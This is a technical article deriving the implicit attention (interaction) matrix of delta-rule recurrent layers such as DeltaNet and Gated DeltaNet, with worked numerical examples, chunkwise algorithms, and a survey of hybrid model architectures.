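# Token-to-token attention matrices derived from delta-rule recurrences (DeltaNet and its variants)

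## Softmax attention, linear attention and the delta rule

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Much of the arithmetic treats each token separately, so some part of the model has to move information between tokens. Since 2017 that part has mostly been attention, which computes a table of weights for how much each earlier token contributes to each later one. DeltaNet and its successors instead use a fixed-size memory that each token partly erases and rewrites. They don't normally compute a table of weights, but the algebra that makes them fast to train also yields one, which could help trace an output back to the tokens behind it.

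### Softmax attention

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query encodes what the token looks up, the key is the address at which later tokens can find it, and the value is the content they get. The output at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}$$

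In practice, models first divide the dot products by the square root of the key dimension. The exponential keeps every weight above zero, and the denominator makes each row of weights sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of values. If the rows of $V$ are the values and the rows of $O$ are the outputs, then $O$ is the attention matrix times $V$. The matrix is lower-triangular because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Layers run many of these computations in parallel, in heads that each have their own matrix. Everything below concerns a single head.

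The matrix also makes softmax attention resource-intensive. A sequence of $L$ tokens needs on the order of $L^2$ weights, and during text generation the model has to keep every past key and value in a cache that grows with the context.

### Linear attention and interference

Linear attention drops the exponential and the denominator. What remains can be regrouped:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)q_t=S_t q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^\top .$$

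The sum in the large brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total. Each term $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix with one row per value dimension and one column per key dimension. The running total $S_t$ is the layer's *state*, and its size does not depend on the length of the text. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) pointed out that, apart from normalization, this layer is the "fast weight" network Schmidhuber described in 1991, in which one network writes the weights of another while it runs.

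The price is interference. Reading the state at a stored key $k_j$ (assume that keys have length one) gives

$$S_t k_j = v_j+\sum_{i\ne j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j),$$

which is the right value plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with $k_j$. Take two tokens with keys $k_1=(1,\,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, whose dot product is 0.6, and let their values be the plain numbers 10 and 20. After both writes the state is $(22,\,16)$. A read at the first key returns 22 where 10 was stored, and a read at the second returns 26 where 20 was stored.

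Only orthogonal keys avoid this, and a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ of them. Schlag and colleagues concluded that a linear attention layer may exceed its capacity once the sequence is longer than the key dimension. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the state in Qwen3.5's recurrent layers as 128×128. Each head therefore has room for at most 128 orthogonal keys, while the newest models in the family accept a million tokens.

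### The delta rule

Linear attention adds the same thing to memory whether or not the memory already holds it. The delta rule, which goes back to Widrow and Hoff's work on adaptive filters in 1960, makes the addition depend on what is there. Before token $t$ writes, the layer reads the memory at that token's own key. The result, $S_{t-1}k_t$, is the *recalled value*. The *write error* is the gap between it and the new value:

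$$e_t=v_t-S_{t-1}k_t .$$

The layer also computes a *write strength* $\beta_t$ from the token, normally a number between 0 and 1. The product $u_t=\beta_t e_t$ is what the token adds to memory at its key:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+u_t k_t^\top .$$

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls $u_t$ a *pseudo-value*. If the memory starts empty, the state is $S_t=\sum_{i\le t}u_i k_i^\top$, which is the linear attention state with $u_i$ in place of $v_i$. Unlike $v_i$, which depends only on token $i$, $u_i$ also depends on everything written to the memory before it.

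Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives the form in which most papers print the rule:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

The matrix $I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ is the *transition matrix*. When $k_t$ has length one, this matrix removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the memory's content along $k_t$ and leaves orthogonal directions unchanged. The second term then writes the new value along $k_t$. Reading with the same key right after the update returns $(1-\beta_t)$ times the value previously stored there plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. At $\beta_t=1$ the new value fully replaces the old one, and at $\beta_t=0$ the memory is unchanged.

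In the example above, with $\beta=1$, the first token still stores 10. Reading at the second token's key then returns 6, because the keys overlap by 0.6, so the delta rule adds the error of 14 at that key instead of the full 20. A read at the second key now returns exactly 20. A read at the first key returns 18.4, which is closer to 10 than the earlier 22 but still far off. The delta rule stores the newest association accurately but can still damage older ones whose keys overlap with it.

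There is another way to arrive at the same update. Treat the state as the weights of a small linear model that should map $k_t$ to $v_t$, and measure its failure by the squared recall error

$$\mathcal{L}_t(S)=\tfrac12\lVert S k_t-v_t\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient with respect to $S$ is $(Sk_t-v_t)k_t^\top$, and the delta rule is one step of gradient descent from $S_{t-1}$ with step size $\beta_t$. Yang and colleagues note that linear attention is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-\langle Sk_t,v_t\rangle$. The gradient of this loss is the same size however well the memory already recalls the value. They offer this as an intuitive reason why linear attention is worse at retrieving information from its context.

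Key length matters more in the delta rule than in linear attention. The transition matrix multiplies the old state along $k_t$ by $1-\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$, and if long keys push this factor below −1, each write amplifies old content. *What Broke & Why* therefore lists unit-length keys as a requirement for stability in Qwen3.5. Some variants let $\beta_t$ range up to 2, which lets the factor go as low as −1 when keys have unit length. Negative factors help with tasks where the model must track something that changes step by step.

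### The decay gate

A delta-rule layer can correct one association at a time and has no quick way to clear out the rest, for instance when a document ends and an unrelated one begins. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore added a *decay gate* $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token and that shrinks the whole old state before the write:

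$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

This is the plain delta rule when $\alpha_t$ is near 1, and it erases the memory when $\alpha_t$ is near 0. The layer reads the recalled value from the state after the decay, so the definitions above need adjusting. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) gives the recalled value as $\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t$ and the write error as $v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t$.

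The gate can weaken recall, as Yang and colleagues found in retrieval tests on models of 1.3 billion parameters. They compared Gated DeltaNet with plain DeltaNet and with Mamba2, a recurrent layer that decays its state and adds to it but does not correct it. When the task was to recall a pass-key from 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba2 30.4%. Forgetting does not help on this task because the filler leaves little in memory that needs clearing. When the task was to find a number among 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, while Mamba2 reached 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Real text fills the memory with things the model does not need later, so a layer seems to need both decay and correction to handle it.

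Later variants use finer-grained gates. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single $\alpha_t$ with a separate decay for each key dimension. Gated DeltaNet-2 also splits $\beta_t$ into one set of gates for erasing and another for writing. Cerruti and colleagues show that each variant reduces to its predecessor when the extra gates all take the same value, so an analysis of the general form also covers the simpler ones.

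### From DeltaNet to current models

Schlag and colleagues introduced DeltaNet in 2021 and tested it on synthetic retrieval, English-to-German translation and small-scale language modelling. It beat ordinary linear attention but attracted little use because it trained slowly. A token's pseudo-value depends on the recalled value, which depends on all the earlier pseudo-values, so their training code had to process the text one token at a time. Graphics processors handle such long chains of small steps much less efficiently than large matrix products.

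Yang, Wang and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2024. They split the sequence into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, and processed each chunk with a few matrix products by using the WY representation, a compact way to write a product of transition matrices. This gives the same result as applying the rule step by step. They used the method to train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, and it outperformed Mamba and another gated recurrent model of the time. In their experiments, a DeltaNet with some attention layers mixed in did better than both a pure DeltaNet and a strong transformer.

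The industry adopted the mixture of delta-rule and softmax attention layers. Sebastian Raschka, who documents the architectures of open models, describes Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, as repeating a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer twelve times. He says the softmax layers remain because a fixed-size state has to compress the past, while softmax attention can go back to individual tokens. Qwen3.5 kept the pattern, and according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), so did the models up to Qwen3.8.

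The newest Qwen generation still combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the model card, describes the model's 40 layers as ten groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one sparse attention layer. The larger Qwen4-Max, available only through Alibaba's API, has the same architecture.

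The Chinese company Moonshot also uses a delta-rule layer, Kimi Delta Attention, first in Kimi Linear and then in Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* count 69 delta-rule layers in both K3 and its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro. According to SemiAnalysis, every fourth layer and the final layer of K3 use attention, and the rest use the delta rule. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

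| Model | Delta-rule layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 full |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 30 Gated DeltaNet | 10 sparse |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 full |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |

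The ratio is close to three to one throughout. Some hybrids use other layers instead of the delta rule. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use Mamba-2 layers, and Ling 2.5 uses a different form of linear attention.

### Layers without attention weights

About three quarters of the token-mixing layers in these models therefore have no attention weights to inspect. The remaining quarter provide fewer than they used to. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small indexer picks at most 2,048 tokens for each query, plus up to three from an unfinished group at the end, from a context of up to about a million tokens.

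*TokenGate* (2026) is a method that learns which prompt tokens a model can drop. In ordinary attention layers, it adjusts the scores that go into the softmax. According to its appendix on Qwen3.5, the Gated DeltaNet layers "have no attention weights" to adjust. The method instead runs the delta-rule layers above its gate on only the kept tokens, starting from an empty memory.

A layer can have attention weights without computing them. In linear attention, token $i$'s value enters output $t$ with weight $k_i^\top q_t$. The weights are a little less obvious in the delta rule. In the two-token example, a query equal to the first key returned 18.4, which is $0.64\times10+0.6\times20$. The output is again a weighted sum of the values, but the first token's weight has dropped from 1 to 0.64 because the second token overwrote part of it. The same should hold for a whole sequence, which would give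 a lower-triangular *interaction matrix* $A$ with $O=AV$, as in attention. Researchers call this kind of matrix *implicit attention* because the layer it describes never computes it.

We can determine by algebra whether such a matrix exists in general and how much computation it takes. How closely it resembles softmax attention is less obvious, since the weights in the example sum to 1.24, while softmax weights sum to 1. It is harder to determine whether the matrix can be trusted as an explanation of what the model did. An attribution, a score for how much each token contributed to an output, is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the model uses. Researchers test faithfulness by removing or altering a token and checking whether the output changes as the attribution predicts.

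## Deriving the interaction matrix from the WY and UT forms

For fixed keys, queries and write strengths, the delta rule's outputs are linear in the values, so a matrix $A$ with $O=AV$ exists for any sequence. In the two-token example, the 18.4 is 0.64 times the first value plus 0.6 times the second. Multiplying out the recurrence gives the entries of $A$ one at a time. The WY and UT forms, which DeltaNet already needs for fast training, give the whole matrix as a product of two triangular matrices.

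### Unrolling the recurrence

Suppose the memory starts empty. After the first token the state is $\beta_1 v_1k_1^\top$. The second token multiplies this by its transition matrix and adds a term of its own:

$$S_2=\beta_1 v_1k_1^\top(I-\beta_2k_2k_2^\top)+\beta_2v_2k_2^\top .$$

The third token multiplies both terms by $I-\beta_3k_3k_3^\top$ and adds another. So each value enters the state once and then passes through the transition matrix of every later token. After $t$ tokens,

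$$S_t=\sum_{j\le t}\beta_j\,v_jk_j^\top\,(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top).$$

The order of the transition matrices matters because they generally do not commute. The oldest is next to $k_j^\top$ and the newest is at the right-hand end.

To get the output, multiply by the query $q_t$. Everything to the right of $v_j$ then collapses into a single number, and that number is the entry of the interaction matrix:

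$$A_{tj}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top\,(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,q_t\qquad(j\le t).$$

Entries with $j>t$ are zero. On the diagonal there are no transition matrices left, and $A_{tt}=\beta_t\,k_t^\top q_t$.

The formula is easier to read from right to left. With unit-length keys, the matrix next to the query removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the query's component along $k_t$. The next matrix removes a fraction $\beta_{t-1}$ of the resulting vector's component along $k_{t-1}$, and so on back to token $j+1$. The weight is $\beta_j$ times the dot product of $k_j$ with what is left of the query. Linear attention uses the original query in this dot product, so the tokens between $j$ and $t$ cannot affect the weight in that layer.

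The interaction matrix depends only on queries, keys and write strengths, just as a softmax attention matrix depends only on queries and keys. Its entry for each pair of tokens is a single number that scales every coordinate of $v_j$ equally, because the transition matrices act on the key side of the state and never mix the coordinates of a value.

### The state as a sum of pseudo-values

The other derivation starts from the pseudo-values and the formula $S_t=\sum_{i\le t}u_ik_i^\top$, which a short induction proves. For one token it holds with $u_1=\beta_1v_1$. Now assume that $S_{t-1}=\sum_{i<t}u_ik_i^\top$. The recalled value at $k_t$ is then $\sum_{i<t}u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)$, a weighted sum of earlier pseudo-values, and the delta rule adds $u_tk_t^\top$ with

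$$u_t=\beta_t\Big(v_t-\sum_{i<t}u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big).$$

The new state has the same form with one more term, which completes the induction.

This is useful because the state no longer appears. A token's pseudo-value follows from the earlier pseudo-values and dot products between keys, so a training program never has to store a $d\times d$ matrix for every token. But the pseudo-values must still be computed one after another, and Yang and colleagues note that the work, on the order of $L^2d$ operations for $L$ tokens, does not fully parallelize.

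Once the pseudo-values are known, the rest is linear attention. Let the rows of $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $U$ be the queries, keys, values and pseudo-values. The *causal mask* $M$ is an $L\times L$ matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Then

$$O=(QK^\top\odot M)\,U .$$

The mask only keeps tokens from reading later ones. All that is missing is a formula for $U$ in terms of $V$.

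### The WY representation

Training also needs a compact form for the product of transition matrices itself, because a chunk of text inherits a state from the chunk before and has to carry it through that product. Multiplying out just two factors already gives four terms:

$$(I-\beta_1k_1k_1^\top)(I-\beta_2k_2k_2^\top)=I-\beta_1k_1k_1^\top-\beta_2k_2k_2^\top+\beta_1\beta_2\,k_1(k_1^\top k_2)\,k_2^\top .$$

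With $n$ factors there are $2^n$ terms. *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)*, a walkthrough by the 2024 DeltaNet paper's first author, describes how this growth makes a more obvious way to parallelize the layer, the *parallel scan*, inefficient. A parallel scan combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, finishing in about $\log L$ rounds. The number of terms grows so quickly from round to round that it makes more sense to treat the products as ordinary dense matrices. The scan then takes on the order of $L\log L\cdot d^3$ operations and must write a $d\times d$ matrix to the processor's main memory at each step.

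The WY representation avoids this by grouping terms. Every term except $I$ ends in some $k_i^\top$ on the right. Collect all the terms that end in $k_i^\top$, call the vector in front of it $-w_i$, and only $n$ outer products remain:

$$P_n=(I-\beta_1k_1k_1^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_nk_nk_n^\top)=I-\sum_{i=1}^n w_ik_i^\top .$$

Induction gives the $w$ vectors too. Adding a factor turns $P_{n-1}$ into $P_{n-1}-\beta_nP_{n-1}k_n\,k_n^\top$. The new vector is therefore $w_n=\beta_nP_{n-1}k_n$, and inserting the assumed form of $P_{n-1}$ gives

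$$w_n=\beta_n\Big(k_n-\sum_{i<n}w_i\,(k_i^\top k_n)\Big).$$

This is the recurrence for $u_n$ with $k_n$ in place of $v_n$. The $u$ vectors describe what the tokens write into an empty memory, while the $w$ vectors describe what those tokens erase from a nonempty memory.

The WY representation comes from numerical linear algebra. A *Householder transformation*, $I-2kk^\top$ for a unit vector $k$, reflects a vector across the hyperplane perpendicular to $k$. Numerical analysts use long products of these reflections to solve least-squares and eigenvalue problems. Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan presented the WY form at a conference in 1985 and in a journal in 1987. It turns many reflections into a few matrix products, which computers of the time could handle efficiently, and DeltaNet's programmers adopted it for the same purpose.

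DeltaNet's transition matrix is a true reflection only at $\beta=2$, but the algebra also works for smaller write strengths. *Accumulating Householder Transformations, Revisited* (Joffrain, Low et al., 2006) states the theorem in a form that covers this case. The theorem assumes linearly independent vectors, and more than $d$ keys in $d$ dimensions cannot be independent, but the assumption is needed only to show that the representation is unique. The induction above doesn't use it, so the result holds for linearly dependent keys, including repeated ones.

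### The UT transform and the correction matrix

The recurrence for the pseudo-values is a system of linear equations. Moving the sum to the left-hand side gives, for each token,

$$u_t+\sum_{i<t}\beta_t\,(k_t^\top k_i)\,u_i=\beta_tv_t .$$

Put the coefficients into a matrix

$$G=\operatorname{tril}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\beta)\,KK^\top,\,-1\big),$$

where $\operatorname{diag}(\beta)$ has the write strengths on its diagonal and $\operatorname{tril}(\cdot,-1)$ keeps only the entries strictly below the diagonal. The entry $G_{ti}=\beta_t\,k_t^\top k_i$ is the share of token $i$'s pseudo-value that token $t$ subtracts when it writes. All $L$ equations together are $(I+G)\,U=\operatorname{diag}(\beta)\,V$, a step that simons blog's *Chunkwise Gated Delta Rule* goes through row by row. The matrix $I+G$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros above, so it always has an inverse, and

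$$U=TV,\qquad T=\Big(I+\operatorname{tril}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\beta)\,KK^\top,-1\big)\Big)^{-1}\operatorname{diag}(\beta).$$

This is the *correction matrix*. Since the $w$ vectors obey the same recurrence, $W=TK$ with the same $T$, and one inversion serves for both.

Inverting a triangular matrix still requires working down the rows in order, or doing something equivalent, so the dependence between tokens remains. It now involves only one number per pair of tokens. Ordinary matrix products then apply the inverse to the long value and key vectors.

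The inverse also has a meaning of its own. Because $G$ is strictly lower-triangular, its powers eventually vanish, and

$$(I+G)^{-1}=I-G+G^2-G^3+\cdots$$

stops after at most $L$ terms. *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)* treats the tokens as points in a graph, with an edge of weight $-G_{ti}$ from each token $i$ to each later token $t$. Entry $(t,j)$ of the inverse is then the total weight of all paths from $j$ to $t$, where the weight of a path is the product of its edges. Suppose all the keys overlap positively. The direct path has a negative weight, because token $t$ subtracts what token $j$ left at its key. A path through one token in between has a positive weight, because that token already subtracted part of the same content and there is less for $t$ to remove. Each further token in between doubles the number of paths, but working down the rows adds them all up without listing them.

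Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers*, proved a closed form for the same entries. For plain DeltaNet and $t>j$ it gives

$$T_{tj}=-\beta_t\,\beta_j\;k_t^\top(I-\beta_{t-1}k_{t-1}k_{t-1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\,k_j .$$

Comparing this with the unrolled formula shows that $A_{tj}$ is $-\beta_t$ times the weight $v_j$ would have if a query equal to $k_t$ read the memory just before token $t$'s write. Row $t$ of the correction matrix therefore gives each source token's contribution to the value recalled for token $t$, with a minus sign because the update subtracts that value.

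The closed form also limits how large the entries of the inverse can get. With unit keys and write strengths of at most 1, no factor in the product can lengthen a vector, so no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, however long the sequence is. Su Jianlin proved this bound for DeltaNet in January 2026, and Sobczyk and colleagues extended it to the gated variants. The bound matters because triangular matrices can be very hard to invert accurately. The condition number, which measures how much inversion can magnify rounding errors, is at most $n^2$ for an $n\times n$ delta-rule matrix, whereas it grows exponentially with $n$ for triangular matrices with random entries.

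A numerically unstable inversion can still ruin a model's output. When Sobczyk and colleagues put one into Qwen3.6, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 76.1% to 0.2%. Current models already compute correction matrices one chunk at a time as they process text, and in the same group's measurements the inversion took up to about 40% of a Gated DeltaNet layer's running time.

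Homer Walker published the idea behind the UT transform in 1988 as part of a solver for linear equations, and Chiara Puglisi rediscovered it in 1992. Joffrain and colleagues report that they later found it independently and published it again because few numerical analysts knew of it. They wrote the product of reflections as $I-\mathcal U\mathcal T^{-1}\mathcal U^\top$, with the reflection vectors as the columns of $\mathcal U$, and called this the UT transform. They liked this form because it lets a program solve a triangular system instead of computing the inverse. The DeltaNet version computes the inverse explicitly.

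The letter $T$ therefore denotes different matrices in different sources. In the 2006 article, it is the triangular matrix before inversion. In Yang and colleagues' paper, it is the transposed inverse of that matrix, provided the write strengths are nonzero. In *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)*, it is the inverse without $\operatorname{diag}(\beta)$, so that $U=T\operatorname{diag}(\beta)V$. Anyone who reuses a matrix called $T$ from existing code to build an interaction matrix should check whether it includes the write strengths.

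### The interaction matrix

Inserting $U=TV$ into the output formula gives

$$O=(QK^\top\odot M)\,TV,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=(QK^\top\odot M)\,T .$$

The left-hand factor is linear attention's matrix, and $T$ contains everything the delta rule changes. If all the keys were orthogonal, $G$ would be zero and $T$ would be $\operatorname{diag}(\beta)$, which leaves linear attention with each value scaled by its write strength.

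A single entry is

$$A_{tj}=\sum_{i=j}^{t}(k_i^\top q_t)\,T_{ij}.$$

Token $j$'s value reaches output $t$ through token $j$'s pseudo-value and through the pseudo-value of each later token, up to $t$, that subtracted some of it. The unrolled formula computes the same entry of the interaction matrix by removing one component after another from the query.

The WY and UT forms must give the same matrix because both give the correct output for every possible $V$. If token $j$'s value is 1 and all the others are 0, the outputs are column $j$ of the matrix, so the two forms must agree on every column. Requiring $O=AV$ for every $V$ also makes $A$ unique. For one particular text with more tokens than value dimensions, many different matrices would map its values to its outputs. However, varying the values while holding the keys fixed is an algebraic device. In a real model, a token's key and value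 both come from that token, so removing it changes both.

### A three-token example

The two tokens from before have keys $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and values 10 and 20. A third token has the same key as the first, a value of 30, and the query $(1,0)$. The dot products between keys are $k_1^\top k_2=0.6$, $k_1^\top k_3=1$ and $k_2^\top k_3=0.6$. The third row of $QK^\top\odot M$ is $[1,\;0.6,\;1]$. Linear attention uses these weights and would return $10+12+30=52$.

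With every $\beta=1$,

$$I+G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&1&0\\1&0.6&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\-0.6&1&0\\-0.64&-0.6&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left entry of $T$ sums the two paths from token 1 to token 3. The direct path contributes $-1$ and the path through token 2 contributes $(-0.6)\times(-0.6)=0.36$, so the entry is $-0.64$. The magnitudes 0.64 and 0.6 in this row are the weights from the two-token example. Token 3 reads the same 18.4 from the memory at $(1,0)$ and writes 11.6, the difference between its value and 18.4.

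Multiplying $[1,\;0.6,\;1]$ by $T$ gives the third row of $A$. Its first entry is $1-0.36-0.64=0$, its second is $0.6-0.6=0$ and its third is 1. The output is exactly 30 because token 3 wrote at full strength to the address that the query reads. The earlier values are still in memory, and a query of $(0,1)$ would give weights of $[-0.48,\;0.8,\;0]$ and an output of 11.2. The first weight is negative because token 2 subtracted part of token 1's value when it wrote.

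With every $\beta=0.5$, the entries of $G$ are half as large and the final factor $\operatorname{diag}(\beta)$ halves the inverse:

$$I+G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&1&0\\0.5&0.3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
T=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\-0.15&0.5&0\\-0.205&-0.15&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row of $A$ is now $[0.205,\;0.15,\;0.5]$. Its first entry, for instance, is $0.5-0.6\times0.15-0.205=0.205$.

The unrolled product should give the same number for $A_{31}$:

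$$A_{31}=0.5\;k_1^\top(I-0.5\,k_2k_2^\top)(I-0.5\,k_3k_3^\top)\,q_3 .$$

Token 3's transition matrix halves the query $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,\,0)$. This vector has a component of 0.3 along $k_2$, and token 2's transition matrix removes half of that component, $0.15\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.09,\,0.12)$, which leaves $(0.41,\,-0.12)$. The dot product with $k_1$ is 0.41, and multiplying by $\beta_1=0.5$ gives the expected 0.205.

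| Layer | Weight of 10 | Weight of 20 | Weight of 30 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 52 |
| Delta rule, $\beta=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Delta rule, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.205 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 20.05 |

Running the delta rule step by step confirms the last row. With $\beta=0.5$, the pseudo-values are 5, 8.5 and 9.95, and the final state is $(20.05,\,6.8)$. The query selects the first component, so the output is 20.05.

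### The matrix in the DeltaNet paper

Yang and colleagues give this matrix when describing what they call the fully parallel form of DeltaNet. They write it as $A=(QK^\top\odot M)\,T$ and also entry by entry, but the entrywise formula, a product of the key, the transition matrices and the query, omits the write strength $\beta_j$. The matrix form is correct, because $T$ includes the write strengths, as does the unrolled recurrence from which they start.

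The omission is easy to miss because the two versions coincide at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$, the entrywise formula would give $[0.41,\;0.3,\;1]$ in the example and an output of 40.1, twice the true one. If all tokens had the same write strength, the error would only rescale the matrix. In a trained model, write strength varies from token to token, so leaving it out can change which tokens appear to matter most. Even a token with $\beta_j=0$, which writes nothing to memory, would get a weight.

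Yang and colleagues avoid the fully parallel form in training because computing $T$ requires a matrix inverse, and without further changes to the algorithm, the work grows with the cube of the sequence length. Splitting the text into chunks keeps each inversion small, but it produces a separate $T$ for each chunk and never the full matrix. They add that the full matrix "could be of interest to the interpretability study for RNNs", and cite two papers that derived similar matrices for Mamba and other gated recurrent layers.

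## Computing the matrix for a whole sequence

The kernels (programs for graphics processors) that run DeltaNet already compute correction matrices, but each matrix covers only one chunk. The inversion routine in vLLM, an open-source system for serving language models, accepts only chunks of 16, 32 or 64 tokens. With 64-token chunks, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 64 small matrices. These give the correct weights within each chunk, which are only 1.6% of the entries on and below the diagonal of the interaction matrix. The other entries link tokens in different chunks. The earlier token affects the later one through the state passed from chunk to chunk, and the kernel never computes a separate weight for each pair.

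### From one chunk to another

Let $S$ be the state that a chunk receives, and let $K$, $W$ and $U$ contain the chunk's keys, $w$ vectors and pseudo-values, with $U$ computed as if the memory had started empty. In the Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues give the chunk's effect under the plain delta rule as

$$S_{\text{next}}=S\,(I-W^\top K)+U^\top K .$$

The first term is what remains of the old state after the chunk's erasures, and the second is what the chunk writes. Unrolling this works as it did for single tokens. Chunk $b$ adds $U_b^\top K_b$, which then passes through the erasures of every chunk between $b$ and $c$, so the state at the start of chunk $c$ is

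$$S_c=\sum_{b<c}U_b^\top K_b\,(I-W_{b+1}^\top K_{b+1})\cdots(I-W_{c-1}^\top K_{c-1}).$$

The outputs of chunk $c$ depend on this state and on the chunk's own values. Let $A_{cc}=(Q_cK_c^\top\odot M)\,T_c$ be the block of weights within the chunk. Substituting $U_c=T_cV_c$ and $W_c=T_cK_c$ into the kernel's output formula gives

$$O_c=A_{cc}V_c+(Q_c-A_{cc}K_c)\,S_c^\top .$$

The matrix $Q_c-A_{cc}K_c$ contains what is left of each query after the chunk's own tokens have removed their components. Inserting $S_c$ and collecting everything that multiplies $V_b$ gives the block that links query chunk $c$ to an earlier source chunk $b$:

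$$A_{cb}=(Q_c-A_{cc}K_c)\,(I-K_{c-1}^\top W_{c-1})\cdots(I-K_{b+1}^\top W_{b+1})\,K_b^\top T_b .$$

To test this on the three-token example with $\beta=0.5$, we put the first two tokens in one chunk and the third in another. The third token's query $(1,0)$ shrinks to $(0.5,\,0)$ within its own chunk. The reduced query's dot products with the two earlier keys are 0.5 and 0.3, and multiplying $[0.5,\;0.3]$ by the first chunk's correction matrix gives $[0.205,\;0.15]$, as before.

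A program can avoid multiplying out the long product by keeping the leftover queries in a matrix $X$. It starts with $X=Q_c-A_{cc}K_c$ and goes backward through the chunks. At each source chunk $b$, it computes $A_{cb}=XK_b^\top T_b$ and then replaces $X$ with $X-A_{cb}K_b$. This multiplies $X$ by $I-K_b^\top W_b$, because $W_b=T_bK_b$.

Because $X$ has one column per key dimension, the formula also limits the rank of each block between chunks to the key dimension. With 128-dimensional keys, this does not restrict a block between two 64-token chunks, whose rank is at most 64 anyway. But the same limit applies to the block below and to the left of any cut through the text, since everything before the cut reaches later outputs through a single state. Cutting 4,096 tokens in the middle gives a 2,048×2,048 block with a rank of at most 128. Each later output therefore weights the first half of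 the text with some mixture of the same 128 patterns, and two 2,048×128 matrices can store the block in an eighth of the space.

### One row at a time

To trace a single output, such as the one at the last token of a question, one row is enough. With chunks of one token, $T_b$ is just the write strength $\beta_j$, and the backward sweep becomes very simple. Start with $g=q_t$ and go from $j=t$ down to $j=1$. At each token, record the weight and then update $g$:

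$$A_{tj}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top g,\qquad g\leftarrow(I-\beta_jk_jk_j^\top)\,g=g-A_{tj}\,k_j .$$

In the three-token example, this procedure records 0.5, 0.15 and 0.205, the entries of the third row from right to left. It requires no matrix inversion and no $d\times d$ matrix.

A decay gate adds one multiplication, $g\leftarrow\alpha_j\,(I-\beta_jk_jk_j^\top)\,g$. The multiplication has to come after the recording step because a gated layer shrinks the old state before it writes (Dborin, *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*). The gate at token $j$ therefore weakens everything older than token $j$ but not token $j$'s own write. Applying the gate too early makes every weight too small by a factor of $\alpha_j$.

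The vector $g$ left over at the end is useful if the memory did not start empty, for instance when the model resumes from a state saved after a shared opening prompt. The output then contains an extra term $S_0g$, the contribution of the initial state $S_0$.

The length of $g$ also shows when it is safe to stop early. With unit keys and write strengths of at most 1, $g$ never gets longer, so no remaining weight can exceed its current length. A gate that stays at 0.99 shrinks $g$ by a factor of more than 20,000 over 1,000 tokens. In plain DeltaNet, $g$ may hardly shrink, because the part of the query orthogonal to all the keys does not change.

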